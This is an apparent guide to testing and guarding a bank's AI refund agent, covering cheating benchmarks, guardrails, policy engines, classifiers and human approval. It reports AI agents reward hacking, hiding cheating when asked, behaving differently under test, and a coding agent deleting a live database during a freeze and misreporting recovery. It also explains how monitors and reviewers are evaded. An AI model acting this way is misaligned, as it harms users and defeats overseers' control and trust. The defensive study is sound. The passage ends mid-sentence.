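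Most models in the study coped well with broken tools but were more sensitive to rewording, so the bank should test the refund agent on several phrasings of each complaint. The most common violation in the customer service tasks was a wrong charge or refund, although the newest models broke the rules much less often. The study used one software setup for each set of tasks, so its scores can't predict how the bank's own agent will do.

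Inconsistency helps attackers because they need only one success. In November 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded a public contest to break the safeguards of 24 models. The most resistant model failed in 0.3 percent of attempts and the least resistant in 11.4 percent. If the attempts were independent, an attacker who made 50 would have a 14 percent chance of breaking the most resistant model and would almost certainly break the least resistant. The bank should therefore report the chance that at least one attack succeeds in the number of attempts it would allow a customer.

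### What Gray Swan's cheating rates tell a buyer

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, launched the tracker in December 2026. One of its tests measures reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a loophole to meet its goal without doing the job properly. For example, if the bank judges the refund agent by how few cases it hands over, the agent could split large refunds to avoid handing them over.

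The test puts 20 models through 25 scenarios and reports the average share of runs in which the agent cheated. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and each variant runs five times, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using. The results vary widely:

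| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

A buyer can safely infer that the models at the top and bottom of this table behave differently. A bank would need a very good reason to build its refund agent on a model that cheated in more than half of its runs. Smaller differences are much weaker evidence. Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could be largely due to chance.

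Each rate also applies only to the model version tested, not to all of a company's models. Google's models range from 8.0 to 62.8 percent, and the rate fell from 14.1 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to 4.1 percent for Opus 5.5. If the supplier changes the refund agent's model to another version, the bank can no longer rely on the old rate.

Gray Swan didn't draw its scenarios from refund requests, so its 0.8 percent rate doesn't mean that 2,000 requests a day would produce 16 cases of cheating. A low cheating rate also doesn't imply that a model is safe in other respects. Models rank differently on prompt injection, where Google's newest are among the strongest. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, though it also sells private evaluations to developers.

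How often agents cheat depends heavily on the setting. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 percent cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected. The refund agent works alone, but it reads notes from earlier cases, and a note about a split refund might have a similar effect. The bank should therefore test the agent with a memory as full as it would be after months of work.

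Evidence of whether an agent cheated has to come from the log of its actions, because the agent's own answer isn't reliable. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

### How a clean result can mislead

The rule of three assumes independent trials, but test cases are often close copies of one another. Suppose the bank's 300 cases come from 12 templates with 25 variants each. If the agent handles one variant of a template correctly, it will probably handle the others too. Kaur uses a standard correction that divides the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of each group and *ρ* measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With *m* = 25 and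 *ρ* = 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 cases count as about 88. The limit on the failure rate rises from 1 percent to about 3.4 percent, or 68 bad cases a day.

The bank can fix this by writing more templates, since extra variants add little. Running the same 60 cases five times shows how consistent the agent is, but it doesn't produce 300 independent trials. The correction is only approximate, and a run with no failures gives the bank no data for estimating *ρ*. The bank then has to take a value from earlier tests that did produce failures, or assume a cautious one.

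Even independent test cases may differ from what customers send. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Real attacks may resemble the test prompts more closely, but Kaur had no collection of real attacks to compare. A clean result on one kind of request doesn't show that failures are rare on another kind. If employees write all the test complaints in tidy English, the bank learns little about how the agent will handle a complaint that a customer writes in Spanish on a phone.

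Drawing test cases at random from last year's requests largely solves this, because the limit then applies to the mix of requests the bank received that year. IMDA also recommends making the test environment as close to the live one as possible, with tools that behave as they will in use, but cautions against giving an agent access to real systems too early. Neither measure covers kinds of request that nobody has sent yet, such as a large number of complaints written by customers' own agents. A small launch under tight restrictions can expose the agent to some of these.

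The bank also needs a way to grade the results. Ordinary code can consistently check whether the agent paid $180 to the right account, but it can't determine whether an email was misleading. At this scale the bank will probably use another AI model for that, and the model can miss failures. If it catches only 80 percent of them, 300 cases without a reported failure support an upper limit on the failure rate of 3/(0.8 × 300), or 1.25 percent, instead of 1 percent. A grader that wrongly flags 2 percent of good answers would also produce about 600 false alarms in 30,000 cases, and the staff who review them may start to dismiss real failures.

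To test the grader, the bank can plant answers it knows are wrong and count how many the grader catches. Employees should also grade a random sample by hand, including answers that the grader passed. However, planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and people make mistakes too. Errors in the test tasks themselves can make a good agent fail or a bad one pass. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the original 50, including wrong answer keys.

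The hardest problem to rule out is that a model may recognize a test and behave differently because of it. Kaur notes that models can deliberately underperform on evaluations they detect. A model could also follow the refund policy more carefully when it infers that someone is checking. Adding more cases wouldn't help, because the same change in behavior would affect every result. The model needs only a few clues to recognize a test, such as customers named "Test User", round amounts or an account with no history.

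The bank can remove those clues by using realistic accounts and past requests. It can also compare how often the agent breaks policy in the tests and in shadow running on live cases. A clear difference would be a warning, though it could come from a different mix of cases. Matching rates would be somewhat reassuring, but the model may have recognized both settings as tests, or neither. Employees can search the agent's logged reasoning for remarks about being tested, but a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. The bank therefore needs limits that don't depend on the model for its most serious risks.

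## Guardrails: limits on what the agent can do

A guardrail is a technical limit that blocks, changes or holds an agent's action as it happens. For example, the payment system can reject a $700 refund from the refund agent, and a filter can remove a card number from an outgoing email. Instead of rejecting the refund, software can also hold it for a member of staff.

Companies also use the word "guardrail" for measures that only make a bad action less likely, such as the instruction "Never pay more than $500". *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) points out that prompting can't stop an action once the agent decides to take it. Training has the same limitation. The supplier adjusts the model so that it tends to refuse harmful requests, but the bank can't inspect that tendency, and the next version may behave differently.

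Monitoring means recording and measuring what the agent does so that people notice problems. If a monitor reports a wrong refund a minute after it was paid, the monitor has worked properly, but the money is gone. The same software can be a guardrail in one place and monitoring in another. For example, the bank's duplicate check is a guardrail if it runs before each payment and can block the payment, but it is monitoring if it runs overnight on the day's payments.

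### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database after its user had ordered it to change nothing. The user, technology entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, was testing the agent and had declared a "code and action freeze", Fortune (2025) reported. The agent deleted data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, then wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't restore it. He recovered the data himself. Most of the details come from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and wrote that it "should never be possible".

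The freeze, whatever form it took, didn't stop the agent's commands from reaching the live database. Replit's later changes included automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better tools for restoring data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation and the planning mode are guardrails because they work even if the model ignores its instructions. The restore tools are for recovery, so they limit the damage from a deletion but don't prevent it.

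### One refund through the layers

Suppose a hotel has charged a customer $320 twice. The refund agent looks up both charges and proposes a payment tool call specifying the charge, the account and the amount. The proposal must pass several guardrails before the payment is made.

The agent makes the call under its own identity, which has only the permissions the job requires. It can draw on one account that holds money for refunds, and it can pay only into the customer's existing accounts. It can't add a payee, so an attacker who fools the model still can't send the money to a stranger.

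The software that runs the agent then compares the call with a list of five allowed tools, which includes the payment tool. Such a list is useful only if the tools are narrow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company suspends users' blanket permissions to run any command or script while its coding agent's automatic checks are on. With those permissions in place, the most damaging commands would bypass the checks. A tool that could run any query on the bank's database would create the same gap for the refund agent.

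The software then checks the arguments, meaning the details of the call. The refund amount must be above zero, at most $500 and no more than the original charge. The charge must belong to this customer, and the bank must not have refunded it already. The software should take the customer's identity from the login and never from the agent's call, because a customer can write anything in a message.

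The call then goes to a rule engine, a separate program that checks it against the bank's rules. Raghav, Pandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, describe one built by their company, SuperAgentX AI. It records who is acting, the action, the thing acted on and the context for every request, then returns Allow, Deny or Approve. Approve holds the action until a person decides on it. If several rules match, Deny overrides Approve, and Approve overrides Allow. If no rule matches, the engine returns Deny. In their banking example, a fraud agent may temporarily hold a suspicious transaction by itself, but it needs a fraud officer's approval to block an account.

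Reviewers should check how the engine ranks its rules and where its input comes from. The engine compares the rules' priority numbers before their decisions, so an Allow rule with a high priority can override a Deny. The prototype also uses a language model to translate requests from ordinary language into its standard form. The rules run the same way every time, but the translation they are applied to may be wrong. For the refund agent, the engine should read the actual payment call. Fixed rules can give wrong answers even when the input is correct. Raghav and colleagues report that their engine decided 94.1 percent of 1,400 benchmark scenarios correctly.

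Spending and rate limits restrict the agent's total activity across many calls. If the payment system enforces the $10,000 hourly threshold from the agent's statement of purpose, the worst day would cost $240,000 instead of $1 million. A daily cap of $120,000 would halve that and still leave room for 50 percent more refunds than usual. A limit of three payment attempts per case would stop the agent from retrying a failed payment thousands of times.

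Fixed rules can't settle some questions, such as whether the two hotel charges are for two nights or whether the customer's message contains a planted command. A classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories such as "allow" and "block", can handle these. It should be able to hold a refund that the earlier layers allowed, but never release one they rejected.

Anthropic gives its classifier the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. The bank can also remove the explanations, but it can't treat a customer's messages as evidence of permission. A programmer who uses a coding agent has the authority to approve its actions, while a customer who writes "this refund is approved" has no authority to approve the refund.

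Finally, the system records the call, the facts it checked, the version of the rules and the decision at each layer. The record must come from these systems, not from the agent's own account. It contains personal data. Kaptein and colleagues suggest keeping the decisions widely available for audit and the contents under stricter control.

### Hard and soft rules

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) divides rules into two types. A hard rule is mandatory, and breaking it always leads to a block or a human decision. A soft rule produces a warning or a risk signal, which the system weighs with the context to decide whether to allow the action or pass it to a person. The left column below gives examples from the framework, and the right column adapts them to the refund agent.

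| Rule in the framework | Type | A version for the refund agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalate payments above a set threshold | Hard | Hold any refund above $500 |
| Require approval for email to recipients outside a trusted list | Hard | Hold any email to an address the customer hasn't registered |
| Flag trades in high-risk securities for review | Soft | Flag refunds of charges more than six months old |
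| Review files written outside approved folders, with a language model's assessment | Soft | Flag case notes that read like instructions |

A hard rule suits a condition that the bank can define in checkable facts and where only a person may allow exceptions. A soft rule suits a condition that is often innocent. Many customers have good reasons to dispute an old charge, so blocking all such disputes would be unfair, but a dispute over an old charge may justify a closer look if the customer's email address was newly registered.

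"Hard" refers to what happens after a rule matches, so a hard rule can still match the wrong cases. One of the framework's hard rules escalates any search that contains words related to credentials or finance. At a bank, nearly every search would match, and staff would soon be handling all 2,000 requests again. Another hard rule relies partly on a language model to recognize destructive computer commands, so it is only as reliable as that model. Cheng and colleagues say they have not yet validated the framework in production, and the refund agent's rules would need their own tests in any case.

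### Why rules on single actions are not enough

A $500 limit on each refund allows the agent to pay one customer ten refunds of $499 on the same day, so the bank pays out $4,990 without anyone's approval. A $500 limit on the customer's daily total stops the second refund, because it would bring the total to $998.

The effectiveness of a payment limit depends on the period it covers and whose payments the bank adds up. A total that resets at midnight allows $499 at 11:59 p.m. and another $499 two minutes later, and up to $14,970 over 30 days. The rolling 30-day limit in the bank's assurance case prevents this. But if ten customers work together and each gets $499, every customer's total is within the limit, and only a total across customers shows the problem.

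Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, examines which rules a gate can enforce exactly when it must decide before each irreversible action. A daily cap on transfers to each recipient is one of them. The gate keeps a counter for each recipient and day, and allows a transfer only if

amount already paid + proposed amount ≤ cap.

The date has to come from a clock that the agent can't change. The gate can also enforce a rule that the agent must send nothing after a user withdraws its access, because this only requires a record of the withdrawal.

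Ray proves that exact enforcement is possible only if every breach of the rule happens at a definite step, and the gate can identify that step from what it has recorded. The rule "The agent must eventually send an explanatory email after every refund" can't be enforced exactly. When the agent proposes the payment, the gate can't determine whether the email will follow, and the money will be gone before a missing email can be noticed. The bank can instead require the agent to submit the email before the payment, and have the payment tool send both. A rule against emailing personal data to unapproved recipients is breached at a definite step, but whatever judges whether the text contains personal data will sometimes be wrong.

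### Policies on paths

Kaptein and colleagues give a general definition of rules that depend on earlier actions. An execution path is the sequence of steps that an agent takes on one task. Each step has a type, an input and an output, and the type is a call to a language model, the use of a tool, or a handover to another agent. Before the next step, a policy function gives the proposed action a score between 0 and 1:

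π_j(A, P_i, s\*, Σ) → [0, 1]

The score is the probability that the action would violate rule *j*. *A* is the agent with its registered details, such as its purpose and owner, *P_i* is its path after *i* steps, and *s\** is the proposed action. Σ is the shared state, which holds facts about all the company's agents and tasks. The function must be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same score) so that an auditor can later reproduce the decision.

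An ordinary permission is a rule based only on the agent and the type of action. It can allow the refund agent to read transactions and send emails, but it can't forbid a risky combination of the two. If rules also take into account the agent's path, meaning its earlier actions in the case, the bank can require the agent to look up a charge before refunding it. The bank can also block all outgoing email in a case once the agent has opened a second customer's record.

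The ten refunds of $499 show why the definition also needs the shared state, Σ. All ten are in the same path if the customer gets them in one conversation, but if the customer starts ten conversations, each path contains a single harmless refund and only Σ holds the day's total. The rule gives a score of 1 if the total would exceed $500 and the path contains no staff approval, and 0 otherwise.

A policy engine, which is a rule engine in the sense used above, combines the scores of all the rules:

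v_i = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)

The combined score is the probability that the action violates at least one rule, assuming violations are independent. If a refund scores 0, 0.1 and 0.2 on three rules, its combined score is 1 − (1 × 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.28. Depending on the company's thresholds, the engine allows the action, steers the agent (for example, by requesting human approval) or blocks the action and ends the task.

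As the number of rules grows, combining scores this way can block actions that no single rule would have stopped. Twenty rules that each give a refund a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64, which may be enough to block it. Related rules make this worse, because one odd feature of a case can raise several scores at once.

The framework also has a risk budget, *B*, which limits the expected number of violations. The company tries to get as much value as possible from its agents' work while staying within that limit. If the objective didn't include value, an engine could meet it perfectly by blocking everything. If the bank counts a wrong refund as a violation, the ten a day in its residual risk estimate are a budget of this kind, and 2,000 tasks with an average score of 0.005 would use all of it.

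That arithmetic requires scores that are real probabilities, so that about seven in ten actions with a score of 0.7 turn out to be violations. Kaptein and colleagues call producing such scores the central open problem. Two of the three are affiliated with Kyvvu, a software company that treats the scores in its own product as severity levels. Kaptein and colleagues' framework is conceptual, and they report no experiments with it. For now, the bank can use the definitions to write rules that score 0 or 1, such as the rule on the refund total, but it shouldn't present a sum of scores between 0 and 1 as an expected number of violations.

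### Rules on aggregate behavior

Raghav and colleagues propose similar rules for their architecture, based on a stored record of agents' past actions. One rule is meant to catch agents using shared storage as an unofficial message board. It holds a write for a security officer's approval if more than five users or agents have written to the same place in 24 hours, one has read what another wrote, and nobody has declared it a collaboration channel. Another rule requires approval for any further action by an agent that has failed more than 12 times in a row, used over two million tokens (small units of text) on reasoning, and tried at least once to go beyond its task.

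To catch the ten cooperating customers, a bank could adapt the first rule to hold a refund if more than three customers' refunds have gone to the same account in a day. A threshold of one would cause many false alarms because families share accounts. These aggregate rules are proposed extensions that the architecture's published tests don't cover.

Shared totals also have to be up to date. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that Kyvvu's shared state can lag when many agents run at once, so the engine may miss a violation. For refunds, the payment system should add each amount to the customer's total before it pays, and subtract it if the payment fails. Two simultaneous refunds then can't both pass a check against the old total.

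These rules apply only to actions that reach the engine, a condition Raghav and colleagues call mediation completeness. Even the Deny default has no effect on a payment route that bypasses the engine.

### What classifiers miss and what they block by mistake

A classifier sometimes misses dangerous actions and sometimes blocks harmless ones. Making it stricter usually reduces the first error and increases the second.

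Anthropic published how often the classifier in its coding agent wrongly blocks actions and how often it misses ones it should block. A fast first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and leans toward blocking. A slower second stage reasons about only the actions that the first stage flagged. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, compared with 8.5 percent for the first stage alone. But they missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

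Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports results from a later version. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, the classifier blocked 89 percent of planted dangerous commands, far more than the testers did. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the classifier with synthetic attacks, and its miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

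How often guardrails block legitimate requests can vary with the classifier and its settings. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) compared two openly available classifiers as filters on medical questions. Both blocked over 98 percent of the harmful questions, but one blocked about five times as many harmless questions as the other. *Parallax* (2026), which proposes a security design for agents, tested 50 legitimate actions at two settings. The strictest setting blocked 18, and the default blocked none.

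| Classifier | Dangerous cases missed | Harmless cases blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, fast first stage alone | 6.6% | 8.5% |
| Anthropic, both stages | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, later version, planted commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B), medical questions | Under 2% | 6.4% |
| ShieldGemma (2B), medical questions | Under 2% | 1.3% |
| *Parallax*, strictest setting | Not comparable | 36% |
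| *Parallax*, default setting | Not comparable | 0% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different cases. They do show that a miss rate is of little use without the rate of wrong blocks. By the rule of three, the result of 0 in 50 is still compatible with a true rate of up to 6 percent, or 120 refund requests a day.

Even a low rate of wrong blocks adds up when the classifier checks every step. If a refund case involves six tool calls and errors are independent, a 0.4 percent rate affects about 2.4 percent of cases, or 47 customers a day. An 8.5 percent rate would affect 41 percent of cases. This is a good reason to use fixed rules for the clear cases and the classifier only for the rest.

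The causes of the errors suggest remedies. In *Parallax*, 14 of the 18 wrong blocks came from a classifier trained to spot attacks in text. The strictest setting applied it to actions such as writing a file or sending an email. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. The bank can avoid much of this second problem by counting an approval only if it comes from the staff system. A fixed rule can check where an approval came from, so the classifier no longer has to interpret a sentence such as "your colleague already agreed".

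A test in which every attack fails doesn't always show that the classifier stopped them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models with the automatic checks on. But without the checks, attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average, so the classifier had almost nothing left to stop. The effect of automatic review is easier to see for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where it cut the attack success rate from 19 to about 6 percent. A bank that wants to measure its own guardrail should run the same attacks with the guardrail on and off.

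Guardrails also slow the agent down. *RealGuard* (2026) describes a classifier that takes about 57 milliseconds per decision, compared with 792 milliseconds for a similar one that first writes out its reasoning. Fixed rules are faster still. Raghav and colleagues measured a median of about 3 milliseconds with 1,000 rules, although a tool for finding personal data added 2.4 seconds on average. Customers would not notice 57 milliseconds, but 2.4 seconds on each of six calls would add more than 14 seconds to a case.

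The larger problem is the effect on people whose requests the classifier blocks by mistake. Anthropic's coding agent receives the reason for a block and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over. That works for programming, but a refund agent that tries again after a block might split the payment to get around it. The bank should send blocked refunds straight to staff and tell the customer how to reach a person instead of returning a standard refusal.

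### What proof belongs in the sign-off

A diagram of the layers is only evidence of design. For the refund agent, the evidence file should also contain test results that answer these points:

- Coverage. Engineers list every route by which the agent can move money, send data or change a record. They mark each route as passing through a guardrail, blocked, or accepted as a risk, which is the audit that Raghav and colleagues recommend.
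- Direct attempts. Testers send forbidden calls under the agent's identity without using the model. If they only ask the agent to pay $700, the model may refuse, and the payment limit goes untested.
- Sequences. Besides the simultaneous payments in the assurance case, testers send two refunds of $499 in one conversation, in two conversations and on either side of midnight.
- Harmless work. Kaptein and colleagues advise running new rules in a flag-only mode, which logs what the rules would have blocked without blocking it. The bank can then count the legitimate refunds among the flagged cases.
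- Reaction to a block. A flag-only trial can't show what the agent does after a refusal. Ray proves that records from agents without a gate may not be enough to predict how they behave with one, so the bank also needs test runs in which the guardrail really blocks.
- Failure of the guardrail. Engineers switch off the rule engine and confirm that payments stop. Kaptein and colleagues consider this the only acceptable default where regulation requires the control.
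- Control of the rules. The assurance case already covers who can change the refund limit. The file needs the same evidence for every other rule.

Tests of the fixed limits remain valid if the supplier changes the model, but the classifier's measured error rates may not. Ray shows that a classifier adjusted on ordinary traffic can lose its guarantee once attackers disguise their requests. The file should therefore give separate miss rates for ordinary mistakes and deliberate attacks.

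The people who tune the classifier should not see all the attacks used to test it. Apollo withheld a separate set of attacks from Anthropic. On that set, the strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 percent of those the earlier version had caught. The bank could ask an outside tester to withhold a set of attempts at refund fraud in the same way, and repeat the hidden test whenever the engineers adjust the classifier.

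## Human approval of single actions

When a guardrail holds a refund for a member of staff to approve, the bank relies on that person to see what the software missed. This is human-in-the-loop oversight. Most of the agent's refunds go out under human-on-the-loop oversight, in which a person only watches. The difference matters most when no staff are available, because held refunds wait for approval while the agent keeps paying the others unwatched.

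### When each kind can work

Prior approval suits actions that can wait and are few enough for staff to examine. If staff spent three minutes on each of the refund agent's 2,000 daily requests, they would need 100 hours a day, which would cancel the benefit to the bank of using an agent.

Watching suits actions that the bank can mostly undo and that happen slowly enough for a person to step in before the harm grows large. If the person watching needs 15 minutes to notice a fault and stop the agent, the agent will issue about 21 more refunds at the usual rate. Those refunds cost about $830 at the average amount, or about $10,000 if the fault makes the agent pay $500 each time.

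For some actions, neither human approval nor human monitoring works, and the bank needs automatic guardrails. An agent that retries a payment thousands of times a minute acts too fast for a person watching it to step in. If an agent emails one customer another's transactions, monitoring would catch it too late to prevent the harm, and there are too many emails for staff to approve each one.

Developers often combine the two kinds. OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asks for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). A user can watch one agent read one inbox, but a bank employee can't follow the refund agent's 2,000 conversations a day and has to check totals and samples instead.

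### How a hold works

Two published designs describe the mechanism in detail. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, separates the decision about an action from its enforcement, which happens in a company's network, identity, device and data systems. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Autonomy*, describe AgentRunner, which runs on a live platform for managing chains of stores. Suppose a customer is owed $700 for a canceled trip:

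1. The agent proposes the payment, and software stops it. Tallam identifies seven points in an agent's work where software can intervene, from forming a plan to sealing the record. The moment just before the action takes effect is the last one at which the bank can stop it without having to undo anything. In AgentRunner, every tool call passes through a single gateway, which halts calls that it scores as medium or high risk.
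2. The system saves its state. Tallam's design keeps the exact call, a checkpoint from which the agent can resume, and an idempotency token, a unique label that stops the payment system from paying the same refund twice. AgentRunner stores the task as "pending approval", and this status survives a restart.
3. A named approver receives the case. The screen shows the proposed payment, the reasons for it and its effects.
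4. The approver decides, and the choice can be wider than yes or no. In Tallam's design, the approver can change the action, for example by reducing the refund to $650 because the customer has already used a $50 voucher. The approver can also let the agent continue with fewer permissions, or undo earlier steps where that is possible.
5. The software checks the case again before paying. The travel company may have refunded the customer while the case waited. The approval must also apply only to the payment that the approver saw, so a changed amount or account needs a new decision.
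6. The agent pays, follows the approver's changes or stops. The record shows who decided, when, and what was on the screen.

Pan and Hou tested AgentRunner on 537 tasks from the live platform. It let 0.5 percent of high-risk operations run without review, compared with 12.8 percent for a single agent without AgentRunner's controls. A second AI model did much of the reviewing, and removing it raised the unreviewed share to 6.3 percent. These figures measure how often a review took place, not whether the reviewer was right. AgentRunner also gives trusted users a one-click option to release operations that the AI reviewer has blocked. A bank should leave this option out for payments.

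### When nobody answers

The designs differ on what happens if no decision arrives. Tallam's "pause" can have a time limit, after which the agent carries on. That may be fine while a technical check finishes, but it would let a payment go through without anyone approving it. Tallam's "escalate" sends the decision to a person or another authority and waits for a response, with no stated deadline. AgentRunner's pending tasks have no stated deadline either. A third option, "defer", has a deadline, after which the software evaluates the case again and may send it to a person. If Anthropic's coding agent is repeatedly blocked while running with no user to ask, the process ends.

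Automatically approving the refund agent's payments would defeat the purpose of the hold, while automatically rejecting them could deny customers money they are legally owed. The bank could instead keep the payment on hold, pass the case to a second approver after 30 minutes and to the shift manager after two hours, and tell the customer about the delay.

### Two hundred approvals a day

If a tenth of requests need approval, staff have 200 cases to review a day. At three minutes each, that is ten hours of work. A person can do perhaps six hours of careful review in a shift, so the bank needs two reviewers every day. That makes 14 shifts a week, which requires three employees, not counting holiday cover.

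The daily total doesn't show how many cases arrive in the busiest hours. If 100 of the cases arrive between 9 a.m. and noon, one reviewer clears 60 by noon, and a customer who arrives then waits two hours while the reviewer clears the other 40. Two reviewers working at the same time could handle all 100.

Sending more cases to human reviewers can make an agent less safe. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes up to a certain number of cases and then gets steadily worse. Sending every action to a reviewer with a capacity of 50 cases let 39 percent of the dangerous ones through. Sending 72 percent of actions let 22 percent through, even though some dangerous actions skipped review. The test actions were deliberately difficult, and Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. On that curve, a refund reviewer with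 a capacity of 50 who handles 100 cases in a day would catch about 76 percent of the bad ones, while four reviewers with 50 cases each would catch them all.

An attacker can also exploit fatigue. In another of Turan's simulations, a malicious action hidden among 50 harmless ones got through 40 percent of the time when the software sent most routine actions to the reviewer, but never when it sent only about a quarter of them. A fraudster could try this on the bank by filing dozens of honest-looking claims just above $500 before the false one.

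### How well people review

People tend to rely too heavily on automated output and discount information that contradicts it, which is called automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people did a labeling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI favorably.

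Developers' figures suggest that approval easily becomes a habit. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. An earlier article put the figure at 93 percent. High approval rates don't prove carelessness, because most requests are harmless. Users also rejected 39 percent of the plans the agent presented, so they object when they have something substantial to judge.

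Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is stronger evidence. During each coding session, the research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped it 13.6 percent of the time, with the rate falling from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic published the result to support replacing manual approval with its classifier. A bank employee whose job is to review refunds would probably do better, but the drop over a session suggests that someone reviewing 100 cases could miss more problems in the later ones. The testers also added little to the classifier, stopping only six of the 116 commands it missed.

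As users gain experience with the coding agent, they seem to move from approving its actions to watching them. New users let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. After 750 sessions the share is over 40 percent, according to Blockchain News, but experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. This shift is reasonable for a programmer who can restore earlier versions of files, but riskier for someone releasing payments.

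People without a software background also approve many agent actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 such people supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Participants who decided on every action approved 40 percent of the excessive ones and spent about eight seconds on each decision. The rate was 32 percent without one of the seven, a harmless phone call to the airport.

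Another group in Yan's study first wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 81 percent of the rules, then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about under those rules. The groups weren't fully comparable, because Yan recruited some participants only for this one. Still, the result matters for sign-off, because human approval listed as a control in the evidence file prevents harm only if the person sometimes refuses.

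### Designing the approval screen

Part of the problem is that reviewers may not see what an action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let actions through automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) tested four versions of an approval screen on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions. In one scenario, a user lets an agent send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies the raw invoices into a report and then asks to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the last step has no reason to object.

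| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

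More information was clearly associated with fewer unsafe approvals, but also with a few more wrong refusals. The evidence that the final arrangement improves on the log is weaker. After statistical adjustment, its advantage was 7.9 percentage points, with a plausible range from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Both versions let through 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps.

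For the $700 refund, a screen that says "Approve payment to customer?" would be close to the top row. A better screen would show the original charge, the version and date of the refund policy, the reason for the hold, and the sentence "This payment would bring the customer's refunds to $1,050 in 30 days." The bank's own systems should supply these facts, because an attacker who has fooled the agent could also get it to write a reassuring summary. Refusing should take no more effort than approving. Requiring one click to approve but a written explanation to refuse would recreate the conditions in which people in the labeling experiment let errors stand.

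### Testing reviewers with planted errors

The bank can measure its reviewers by adding invented cases to the queue, blocked so that no money can leave. If it plants five errors a day, it will have 100 after 20 days. Reviewers should know that the queue contains invented cases, but not which ones they are. The errors should be of several kinds, such as a charge that the bank has already refunded, an amount above the original charge, or a policy that expired last year. The bank also needs to include some correct cases that look suspicious, because a reviewer who refused everything would catch every error.

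Suppose the reviewers catch 70 of the 100. The 95 percent confidence interval is approximately
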